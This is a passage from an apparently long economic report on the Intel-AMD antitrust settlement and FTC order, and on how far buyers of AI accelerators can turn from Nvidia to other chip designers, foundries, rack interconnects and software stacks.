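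Several things changed at once, which weakens this evidence. Intel dropped most of the restrictions around the start of 2006, and AMD's share then doubled within about a year, but AMD had also gone from one processor factory to two in 2005. Eizenberg and colleagues say that Acer bought more from AMD after 2006 although Intel had not restricted it, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that Intel did restrict Acer. They also had to estimate Intel's payments to most PC makers from its advertised rebate of 3 per cent, and its actual payments to Dell were far above that rate. They report that lawsuits against Intel encouraged PC makers to use AMD processors, but one of their two methods shows no clear effect.

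AMD was partly responsible for its own shortage of capacity. A former executive blamed its decision to build a factory in Dresden with borrowed money at least a year before it needed one. By 2009, Intel had dropped most of the restrictions but had much better chips, and AMD had lost much of the market share it had gained. The restrictions probably kept AMD smaller than it would have been, particularly from 2003 to 2005, but removing them was not enough for AMD to keep its gains.

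### The settlement of 2009

Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in November 2009, and AMD dropped its lawsuits. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2009), an investor filing that includes the contracts, Intel also agreed not to reward customers for buying only from Intel or for limiting or delaying their purchases from AMD. These restrictions were to last ten years, or until Intel's share of the PC processor market had stayed below 65 per cent for a year.

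Intel and AMD could not agree about discounts that apply to all of a customer's purchases once the customer reaches a target, like the one in the example above. The settlement allowed Intel to offer these discounts, though AMD could still ask regulators to ban them.

A new cross-licence replaced the 2001 agreement. AMD no longer had to pay royalties, and the licence covered patents that either company filed over the next five years. AMD could still have other companies make its chips, which had become essential because earlier in 2009 it had moved its factories into GlobalFoundries, a new company set up with an outside investor. Intel had claimed that this move broke the old licence, but it dropped the claim and signed a separate patent agreement with GlobalFoundries.

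The licence did not cover processors that fit Intel's sockets, so PC makers still needed separate circuit boards for AMD's chips.

### The order of 2010

The FTC went further than the settlement in several ways. Its *Decision and Order* barred Intel from discounting all of a customer's chips once the customer reached a purchase target, though Intel could still charge less for each chip above the target. The order also barred Intel from rewarding customers based on the share of their chips they bought from Intel. Intel could ration chips in a shortage, but not to punish a customer for dealing with a competitor.

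Other terms dealt with the suppliers themselves:

| Subject | What Intel had to do | What the order left out |
|---|---|---|
| VIA's x86 licence | Offer five more years, to April 2018, and confirm that VIA could lawfully sell x86 processors | Chips that fit Intel's sockets |
| Use of foundries | Let AMD, VIA and Nvidia show their licence terms to foundries and customers, and confirm those terms on request | Any new right to use a foundry |
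| Change of control | Wait 30 days before suing a buyer of AMD, VIA or Nvidia over patents, and offer a one-year truce for negotiations | Any duty to give the buyer a licence |
| PCI Express | Keep this standard connection on its main PC and server platforms for six years | One low-power chip that Intel was already developing, until June 2013 |

Without the foundry terms, a foundry or PC maker that could not see AMD's licence might have refused to deal with AMD for fear that Intel would sue. Intel gave up almost nothing by removing that fear.

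Graphics chips exchange data with the main processor through a connection called PCI Express. The FTC alleged that Intel saw Nvidia as a threat because Nvidia's graphics chips were starting to do general computing work. In 2010 the FTC acted to protect Nvidia as a possible alternative to Intel, a dominant chipmaker, and it wanted companies such as Nvidia to be sure that their products would still connect to Intel's processors.

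None of this created a government-required second source like those the Pentagon had once demanded. Intel did not have to hand over a design or any manufacturing data, and no new company gained the right to make x86 chips. The FTC did not try to end Intel's monopoly, which it thought Intel had gained largely through innovation. It required Intel to make certain offers, but VIA and the others could refuse them, and PC makers could still buy all their processors from Intel. The extension of VIA's licence came closest to a required second source, because the government required a dominant firm to keep licensing a competitor. But VIA was already too small to replace much of Intel's output, and a longer licence did not give it customers or factories.

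The change-of-control terms in the 2009 cross-licence limited AMD's position. Both companies' rights end if another company takes over either of them. A richer company that wanted to buy AMD and build it into a larger x86 supplier would have had a year to negotiate with Intel. If they failed to agree, Intel could sue it for patent infringement.

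## Who supplies AI accelerators, and which factories they share

In 2010 the FTC protected Nvidia because its graphics chips might one day compete with Intel's processors. Nvidia now dominates the market for AI accelerators, and companies that need them worry about depending on Nvidia as IBM's purchasing department worried about depending on Intel. How exposed they are depends on how much other designers can supply and whether those designers use the same factories as Nvidia.

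### Five designers, measured in several ways

Accelerators vary so much in speed that counting chips can mislead. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, therefore converts them into "H100-equivalents". It compares each chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100s. The database includes chips that cloud companies make for themselves.

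Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses this unit to measure shipments in the last quarter of 2025. The shares below are fractions of the five companies' combined total.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of computing power | How outside customers get the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Buy them, or rent them from many cloud companies |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | Mostly rent them from Google, though some now buy or lease whole systems |
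| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Buy or rent them |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | Rent them from Amazon |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Buy or rent them, mainly in China |

Google has probably kept about the same share of the market since then, although its shipments have grown quickly. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026) that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, roughly twice the figure in the table. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of all the accelerators sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so the whole market has probably doubled too.

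Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026. That estimate must include the cloud companies' own chips, because Nvidia's share would be 89 per cent if Google and Amazon were left out.

Nvidia's share is even higher in figures that cover only GPUs. In *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, Zheng (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Futurum that Nvidia has 95 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs and AMD about 4.5 per cent. Zheng does not say whether Futurum measured revenue or units. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are not GPUs, so a company that could use them has more choice than these figures suggest.

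Revenue is harder to compare. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, an American chip company that took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That total also includes networking chips and accelerators for other customers.

The figures for Amazon and Huawei are less certain than those for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Huawei matters mostly inside China, where the OECD puts its share of the 2025 accelerator market at 28 per cent and Nvidia's at 54 per cent. China is a much smaller market than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that it has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips made there,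 while 72 per cent has gone to the United States.

### From private chips to chips for sale

Until recently, companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud, but Google now supplies whole TPU systems to other companies. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) describes three steps that became public within two days in October 2026. OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Oracle said it would offer them in its own cloud from 2027, the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, disclosed $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom.

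Zheng reports that Google claimed nearly 100 TPU customers in November, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. In that total, a university that rents a few chips for a month counts the same as a laboratory that leases a data centre full of them.

Amazon has said it might sell Trainium systems too, but it supplies the chip to outsiders mainly through its own cloud. A customer who chooses Trainium to avoid Nvidia depends on Amazon for the chip, the building, the network and the power.

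### What the largest buyers have arranged

OpenAI's agreement with AMD shows what a large buyer can get from a small supplier. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply accelerators that would draw up to six gigawatts of power, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. It also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it takes more chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets, the highest of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

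AMD is in effect paying OpenAI to adopt its chips, much as sellers in Farrell and Klemperer's model pay to win a first sale. The warrant is safer for AMD than such a payment, because OpenAI gets little if it buys little. It also gives OpenAI a reason to want AMD to succeed, just as IBM had a reason to want Intel to succeed once IBM owned a fifth of it. A start-up that buys a few thousand chips could not expect such terms.

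Other buyers have placed large orders with AMD. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals* reports that Oracle planned to start with 50,000 of AMD's MI450 accelerators in the third quarter of 2026. AMD sells them in Helios, its first system to fill a whole rack. Zheng also lists Meta and OpenAI as customers.

OpenAI also has its own chip, designed with Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping it by September 2026. Broadcom was also working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion was for one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic.

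OpenAI still has close financial ties to Nvidia. Parekh cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. The Ohio agreement partly resembles Intel's loyalty rebates, but it covers a single site and leaves OpenAI free to buy from other suppliers elsewhere.

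Anthropic has spread its orders across Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but Parekh calculates that about half of its nearly $800 billion in computing commitments involves Google. The sum includes $114.5 billion for Google's cloud, some of which may pay for other chips, and up to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend but has not yet committed. Even if the true figure is much lower, a company that avoids depending on Nvidia can still become heavily dependent on another supplier.

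### Leverage then and now

IBM's orders once made up about a fifth of Intel's revenue. Nvidia's largest customers each seem to matter less to it, on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners notes that the four or five largest together accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, or an average of 10 to 12.5 per cent each. If they all pressed for the same thing, they would have more leverage than IBM had, but they compete with one another and each would like to be supplied first.

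Nvidia also has less to fear from losing an order than Intel did. When IBM was choosing a processor, Intel was still trying to establish the 8086 and Motorola had a good alternative. *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026), says that in March 2026 Huang predicted a $1 trillion backlog of orders by the end of the year. With a backlog that large, another customer would probably take any chips that OpenAI or Microsoft turned down.

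A credible alternative can still get a buyer a better deal. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues that customers gain from adopting TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to a customer who might leave. By Parekh's account, OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, a new deal with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use TPUs. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI bluffing about a switch to get better terms, but it does not prove that the TPUs produced the deal.

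IBM used its leverage as a buyer to get Intel to share its design with AMD. Today's buyers have used theirs differently, and none of the deals above lets another company make Nvidia's accelerators. Google's TPU was at first more like IBM's 1983 licence, because it protected one large company from a shortage and did little for others. Outsiders benefit more directly now that Google supplies them with systems, though they have to adapt their software.

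Smaller buyers depend on the actions of a few large ones. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2026 that customers with no interest in designing their own chips made up a huge market beyond such companies. Kress had an obvious reason to say so, but few companies could afford to design an accelerator.

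### After Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after press reports about his private life, and commentators predicted that customers would look for other suppliers. Chester Spatt, a finance professor, told the Associated Press that buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". According to Zheng's figures, Nvidia's shares fell 11 per cent in the four trading days to 12 November, while AMD's rose 30 per cent and Broadcom's 24 per cent.

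These are investors' expectations about orders, and most of the actual moves came before Huang left. OpenAI's TPU plan and Oracle's announcement date from October. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* also says that chips from smaller rivals such as AMD were starting to win customers before his departure. One executive quoted by the Associated Press thought Nvidia's lead would be hard to close because the company releases a better chip whenever a competitor catches up. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, NPR reported, removing the immediate reason for alarm. The coverage suggests that large customers are adding suppliers, but gives little sign that they are buying less from Nvidia.

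### The factories behind the designs

The designers in the table look much less separate once their chips go into production.

| Step | Main suppliers | Designers that rely on them |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the design into a chip layout | Broadcom | Google, and OpenAI for its own chip |
| | Marvell and Alchip, alongside Amazon's own team | Amazon |
| Making the processor | TSMC | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
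| Joining processor and memory | TSMC | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |

Google decides how a TPU should work. Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains. If OpenAI replaced some of its Nvidia chips with TPUs and others with its own chip, it would depend on Broadcom for both replacements.

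TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data says that the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use dies from TSMC's two most advanced families of processes at the time, known as 3 and 5 nanometres. Epoch puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity for such chips at 85 to 95 per cent. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, so a blockade or a severe earthquake there could interrupt four of the five designers at once. American export controls keep the fifth, Huawei, from using TSMC, and it relies on Chinese factories, with its government's support.

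An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC joins the two on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging. Virtually all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

Packaging and memory limited the supply of accelerators in 2025 more than dies did. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced dies. TSMC could have made more accelerator dies by making fewer for phones and computers, but data centres could not have used them without more packaging and memory.

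TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to an estimated 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts expected 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026.

Memory has remained scarce and become more expensive. Its share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026). The analysis also reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion, citing the same cause.

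The memory in AI accelerators comes from three companies, but SK Hynix has more than half the market, so Samsung and Micron could not quickly replace it.

These shortages limit how much a new chip designer can add to the total supply. Suppose TSMC can package 100 accelerators a month, 80 for Nvidia and 20 for AMD, and that each takes the same amount of work. A government then pays AMD to double its order. AMD gets 40 and Nvidia gets 60, so customers have a stronger second supplier but the same number of chips. To get more chips, the government would have to pay for packaging lines and memory factories.

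Samsung and Intel could each become a second foundry. Samsung, the next largest after TSMC, has sought orders for custom accelerators, and the OECD says Intel has reportedly started large-scale production of very advanced chips in the United States. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's forecast that Google's plans could push it to use Intel's factories. Samsung and Intel would still need machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of equipment for printing the finest circuits. A stoppage at ASML would probably do less immediate harm than one at TSMC, because machines already in factories could keep working for a time.

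### How much a second designer reduces the risk

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of a shared foundry. Suppose that in any year each designer has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to supply chips, the foundry has a 3 per cent chance, and these failures are independent. With one designer, customers get chips only if both the designer and the foundry keep working. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15 per cent, so customers have a 7.85 per cent chance of getting no chips.

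If two designers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But both need the same foundry, which has a 3 per cent chance of failing, so the chance of losing all supply is 1 − (0.9975 × 0.97), or about 3.24 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all supply |
|---|---|
| One designer, one foundry | 7.85% |
| One designer able to use either of two foundries | 5.09% |
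| Two designers sharing one foundry | 3.24% |
| Three designers sharing one foundry | 3.01% |
| Two designers, each with its own foundry | 0.62% |
| Two designers, each able to use either of two foundries | 0.34% |

If the foundry could never fail, a second designer would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. With a shared foundry that can fail, the risk falls by only a little more than half. If *d* is the chance that a designer fails, *f* the chance that the foundry fails and *n* the number of designers, the chance of total loss is *f* + (1 − *f*)*d*ⁿ. Adding designers can never reduce it below *f*.

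On these numbers, a buyer with one designer and one foundry should add a second designer first. After that, it should add a second foundry, which helps a great deal, rather than a third designer, which hardly helps. Nvidia's customers can already choose from several other designers, so they are closer to the position of a buyer with two designers and one foundry, at least if their software will run on the alternatives.

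The assumption that designers fail independently is optimistic. An American export ban could cut off a foreign buyer from both Nvidia and AMD on the same day, and a memory shortage hurts every designer at once.

Total loss is also an extreme case. Suppose the larger of two designers makes 90 per cent of the chips and the smaller makes 10 per cent. If the larger fails, customers still lose 90 per cent of their supply, and the chance of losing at least that much is 7.85 per cent, the same as with one designer. The average annual loss also stays at 7.85 per cent of supply however the two designers divide the market, unless the surviving designer can increase its output.

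To replace Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 while maintaining its own, AMD would have had to supply about 14 times as much computing power as it did, and Google four times as much. Even if Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei had all expanded together, each would have had to nearly triple its output.

A shared foundry could help if Nvidia failed because of a design flaw or trouble inside the company. TSMC would then have idle production lines and packaging capacity that it could offer to AMD or Google. AMD would not have to build a factory first, as it would have in the 1980s and 1990s. But TSMC would still have to make the wafers, and Epoch estimates that about ten weeks pass between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. AMD would also need the memory that Nvidia had ordered, which Nvidia or its creditors might prefer to sell to the highest bidder.

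## Whether one maker's AI hardware can stand in for another's

AMD could take over production lines at TSMC that Nvidia no longer needed, but those lines would then make AMD's accelerators, and many of the waiting customers have planned their data centres around Nvidia's. Computer makers in 1982 had a simpler arrangement, in which a second company made the same chip. For hardware, premise 3 holds if someone could arrange for a second company to make the same accelerator, or if customers could use another maker's accelerator instead.

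### Copying an Nvidia chip

Intel could give AMD both the 8086's design and the data for making it, but Nvidia can give another supplier only a design, because the manufacturing process belongs to TSMC, which has no reason to teach it to other foundries.

If a government made Nvidia license its newest accelerator to AMD, customers would gain a second seller, but TSMC would still make all the chips because AMD would order from it too. To add a second manufacturer, someone would have to adapt the design to Samsung's or Intel's process.

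Designers fit each chip to one foundry's process. ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from an American think tank, explains that they work from a process design kit supplied by the foundry. The kit describes the transistors and wiring the foundry can make. A chip's logic (what it calculates) can move to another foundry, but engineers have to redo the physical layout. Synopsys' *Showcasing AI-Driven Analog Design Migration at Samsung SAFE Forum* describes moving one small circuit between two Samsung processes. Engineers matched each type of component and wiring layer in the old kit to its counterpart in the new one, and software then adjusted the circuit across hundreds of operating conditions. Moving an accelerator between companies would be harder, because it has billions of transistors and two companies' processes differ more than two of Samsung's. The differences between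 companies are probably growing, because the three leading foundries no longer follow a common industry plan, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC*.

The new foundry then has to make masks and samples, and the customer has to test the samples before mass production starts. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, estimated in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that preparing a product for an advanced process takes two to three years and raising output takes another one to two. Wei was explaining why he did not fear competition from Intel, so he had a motive to make switching foundries sound slow. But experts cited in Creative Strategies' *The Competitive Landscape in the Global Semiconductor Foundry Industry* also thought moving a design to Intel would take more than a year, even in ideal conditions.

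Nvidia aims to complete a new data-centre design every year. If Wei is right, a licensee that began adapting a design on the day it went on sale would reach full production three to five years later, when Nvidia would be selling chips three to five generations newer. For its version to be useful, the licensee would have to start work at the same time as Nvidia, before anyone knew whether the chip would sell.

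Designing a second version would also be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry Hopes to Gain Clients As Chip Designers Ease Geopolitical Risks* cites an estimate of $540 million for an advanced design on a 5-nanometre process. A second version should cost less than a new design, though newer processes cost more. If it cost the full $540 million, a company selling a million accelerators would need to recover $540 on each, while one selling 20,000 would need to recover $27,000. Nvidia could easily afford that, but a start-up probably could not.

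### Chips made at two foundries

Apple had two foundries make the A9, the processor in its iPhone 6s of 2015. Samsung's version measured 96 square millimetres and TSMC's 104.5. Both ran the same software, but some owners suspected that Samsung's drained the battery faster. In one trial, after twelve runs of a speed test, a phone with TSMC's chip had 77 per cent of its charge left and one with Samsung's had 71 per cent. Apple said that battery life in real use varied by only 2 to 3 per cent. Smith and Ho (2015), in *Analyzing Apple's Statement on TSMC and Samsung A9 SoCs*, thought Apple was probably about right. Chips from a single factory also vary, so a test of one phone of each kind cannot separate the foundry's effect from ordinary variation between chips.

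The two versions were close substitutes for phone buyers, but they caused Apple more trouble. According to an account that ICLE quotes, Apple's chip team found managing both foundries "nightmarish", and Apple moved to TSMC alone. It negotiated a contract meant to put TSMC's survival at risk if TSMC let Apple down. ICLE, which opposes intervention in the chip market, uses the story to argue that relying on one foundry is usually efficient. Still, Apple could afford two foundries and had already made the arrangement work.

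Tesla is now trying the same thing with AI5, a chip for its cars and robots. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that TSMC and Samsung will make "slightly different versions" and that Tesla's software should work identically on both. TSMC is using a 3-nanometre process and Samsung a 2-nanometre one. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Samsung's version reached tape-out, when designers hand over the finished layout, in about July 2026, several months after TSMC's. *Samsung’s Texas fab enters production for Tesla’s AI5 chip on 2nm* (Electrek, 2026) reports that Samsung expects to make Tesla's chips in volume at its Texas factory in the second half of 2027. So even a company that planned for two foundries may wait more than a year after the second tape-out for large deliveries.

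Tesla may soon need Samsung, the second foundry for its AI5 chip. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Taiwanese press report that a shortage of 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC could delay the chip's large-scale use in cars until 2028. Samsung could make up the shortfall if its version is ready and enough of its chips work.

Nvidia already buys wafers from both Samsung, which makes its LPU, a chip for running AI models, and TSMC, which makes its main accelerators. Neither foundry can make the other's chips unless Nvidia has prepared a second version of them. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company could move its production if it had to. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Says He Can Switch From TSMC If Needed* quotes him as accepting that performance or cost might suffer, but he did not say how long the move would take. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026)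 warns investors that qualifying a new foundry could add expense and cause delays.

A Samsung-made version of an Nvidia chip would protect customers about as well as Intel's second 386 factory did. It would help if TSMC stopped production, but would not protect them from high prices or rationing.

A government could instead let other companies copy Nvidia's chips without Nvidia's help. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* speculates that governments might one day permit exact clones of an Nvidia GPU. It compares this to antitrust authorities making IBM allow its mainframe software to run on Amdahl's and Hitachi's machines. A clone would be a compatible rival, like AMD's 386. But to replace Nvidia's chip in an existing machine, it would also have to work with the rest of the rack.

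### A rack instead of a socket

A PC maker that switched from Intel's 386 to AMD's put a different chip in the same socket, but companies that train the most capable AI models buy whole racks. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 accelerators through NVLink, its own high-speed connection. The latest version carries 260 terabytes a second across the rack, or about 3.6 per accelerator.

The accelerators need such fast links because a large model does not fit in one accelerator's memory. Engineers split the model across a group of many accelerators, which must exchange results at each step of the calculation. The *scale-up* network connects the accelerators within a group, and the *scale-out* network connects the groups. Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) notes that Ethernet, the standard technology for office and data-centre networks, has long dominated scale-out networks.

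A rival accelerator can be fast enough on its own and still be a poor substitute if it has too little memory. Suppose a model needs 10 terabytes of memory. It fits on a group of 72 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, which has 13.8 terabytes in total. With 128 gigabytes each, the group has only 9.2 terabytes, and engineers would have to compress the model or spread it over a second group.

Mixing two makers' chips in a group also causes problems when one maker's chips are slower. Suppose half of the 72 chips run at full speed and half at 80 per cent. If each gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips wait for the slow ones at every step, and the group does only as much as 57.6 fast chips. Giving the slower chips less work could raise that to 64.8 at best, but programmers would have to write and tune software for the uneven split.

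### Who controls the connections

Several groups now offer ways to build a scale-up network:

| Connection | Who controls it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Nvidia | In use at large scale |
| NVLink Fusion | Nvidia, which licenses it to other chip designers | Launched in May 2025; Marvell and d-Matrix among those that have adopted it |
| UALink | A consortium with AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft among its founders | Version 1.0 in April 2025, 2.0 in April 2026; no production hardware by spring 2026 |
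| Scale-Up Ethernet | Broadcom wrote it and contributed it to the Open Compute Project, an industry group | Version 1.0 in September 2025 |
| ESUN | The Open Compute Project, with Nvidia and AMD both among the founders | Version 1.0 in early 2026 |

NVLink Fusion lets another company's processor or accelerator join Nvidia's network. TechRadar, citing TechPowerUp, reports that such chips must connect to Nvidia products and that Nvidia keeps control of the communication controllers and the licensing of its switches. The terms may vary. In *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce*, Liang notes that Marvell must support NVLink Fusion in return for Nvidia's $2 billion investment, but not necessarily Nvidia's switch.

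Nvidia announced that the start-up d-Matrix would connect its next accelerators through NVLink and use Nvidia's rack design and scale-out network. A customer could then buy fewer Nvidia accelerators, but would still depend on Nvidia for the surrounding equipment. If later versions of NVLink require a new licence, d-Matrix would depend on Nvidia too, much as AMD once depended on Intel for each new processor.

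Intel kept AMD out of its later sockets. Nvidia has been more generous, but it can use the terms to protect its other sales. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* calls the arrangement a soft form of lock-in.

No single chip designer controls the UALink standard. Its first version allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a group, and the second lets the network do some of the calculation. But the consortium released the second version before production hardware for the first had arrived, so buyers had little chance to see how well different makers' equipment worked together. AMD's Helios racks carry UALink traffic over Ethernet switches, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*.

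ESUN adapts Ethernet for use inside the group. Ordinary data-centre messages carry an IP header, the addressing information that routers use to find a path through a large network. Messages inside a small, fixed group cross only one switch, so ESUN drops the header to send less data. Nvidia helped found the project, but it can support ESUN while still selling NVLink as the faster choice.

An open connection standard can let a buyer choose between makers of switches, and let a new chip designer avoid inventing its own network. But accelerators that use the same connection can still differ in size, memory, power supply and cooling. A standard that covered only the connection would therefore not let a buyer replace Nvidia's accelerator with AMD's, as a shared socket would.

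### What a data centre can keep

When a company changes accelerator suppliers, it can keep more of the building than of the rack:

| Part | Can the company reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Building and electricity connection | Yes |
| Power distribution and cooling plant | Usually, if the new racks need similar power and cooling |
| Scale-out network | Largely, if it uses ordinary Ethernet |
| Scale-up switches and cables | Only if the new accelerators use the same connection |
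| Racks and the trays inside them | Only if both makers follow the same rack design |
| High-bandwidth memory | No, because it is part of the accelerator's package |

Power and cooling may limit how many new racks fit. A hall with 12 megawatts for its racks can hold 100 that draw 120 kilowatts each, but only 60 that draw 200. If the new racks need liquid cooling and the hall has only air cooling, the company must also install pipes and pumps. Nvidia faces this problem even with its own customers, and warns in its annual report that they may put off buying a new design if their data centres are not ready.

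A company that switches to another maker's AI hardware can keep some of the parts that take longest to obtain, such as its electricity supply. Cloud companies told Wei that they had started arranging their current supply five or six years earlier. A company with power and a suitable hall can therefore install another maker's racks much sooner than it could build a new site.

The scale-out network is already fairly open. Meta (2025) runs its own software on switches built around different companies' chips, including Nvidia's. A buyer with such a network can keep its accelerators when it changes switches, and at least some of its switches when it changes accelerators.

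### Separate clusters

Large buyers can avoid most of these problems by not mixing different makers' chips within a cluster. The Next Platform points out that Anthropic and Meta use data centres full of Google's TPUs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI use Amazon's Trainium. Each cluster has its own racks and connections, and the buyer decides which jobs to run where. It could train a model on one maker's accelerators and run it for customers on another's.

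Frequent purchases make it easier to bring in a second supplier. Suppose a company has 100,000 Nvidia accelerators, retires 20,000 of them in a year and expands its total to 150,000. It must buy 70,000 new ones. If half come from a second supplier, that supplier accounts for 23 per cent of the total after one year, without the company replacing any working Nvidia chips early. If the company expands by half again the next year, retires another 20,000 of the original chips and splits its order the same way, the second supplier's share reaches 37 per cent.

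This is good evidence that hardware does not prevent large buyers from adding suppliers, and it makes a licensed copy of Nvidia's chip seem less necessary. But separate clusters are less flexible than a common pool. A company with 60,000 accelerators from one maker and 40,000 from another cannot easily use all 100,000 for one training run. It may also need two sets of spare parts and two repair teams.

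A second cluster also helps most if the company builds it before needing it. If Nvidia stopped shipping, the Nvidia accelerators already installed would keep working, so the company would at first lose only new capacity and replacements. A company that already ran AMD's racks could try to order more. One that had never used them would join the same queue, but would also have to test the racks and perhaps alter its data halls. Nvidia has sometimes waited more than 12 months for supplies, and a sudden rush to its competitors could leave them waiting just as long.

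Companies too small to fill a data centre can rent accelerators from a cloud provider, which handles the racks, cooling and networks. A customer can then switch to another maker's accelerators as soon as its programs run on them, provided the cloud provider has some available.

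## Software written for Nvidia chips, and the cost of moving it

PC programs ran unchanged on AMD's 386, but someone has to adapt a program written for an Nvidia GPU before it can run on an AMD GPU or a Google TPU. Premise 3 therefore holds for software only if buyers can afford that work and finish it before they need the other chip.

### One multiplication, from program to chip

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Programmers usually build the model in a framework, a collection of ready-made parts such as the open-source PyTorch. Multiplying two matrices takes one short line of PyTorch, and that line is the same whichever chip does the work. The differences start below it:

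| Step | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch, usually with some changes |
| Software that chooses how to multiply | cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library | hipBLASLt, AMD's matrix library | XLA, a compiler that can plan many steps together |
| Kernel | Tuned for Nvidia's processing units and memory | Tuned for AMD's | Tuned for Google's |
| Machine code | Nvidia's | AMD's | Google's |

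A kernel is a short program, tuned to one kind of chip, that does one step of the arithmetic. A matrix kernel for a GPU cuts the result into rectangular tiles and gives each of the chip's processing units a tile to calculate. The best tile size depends on the chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) lists 148 processing units for Nvidia's B200 and 256 for AMD's MI350X, although the two chips' peak speeds are only about 2 per cent apart.

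Suppose a kernel written for the B200 cuts a result into 148 equal tiles, which the B200 calculates all at once. On the MI350X, 108 units are idle and each unit is slower, so the job takes about 1.7 times as long (ignoring delays in fetching data). If a programmer cuts the same result into 256 tiles, the MI350X finishes slightly ahead of the B200. Both versions give the right answer, so a test that checked only the answer would not detect the slowdown.

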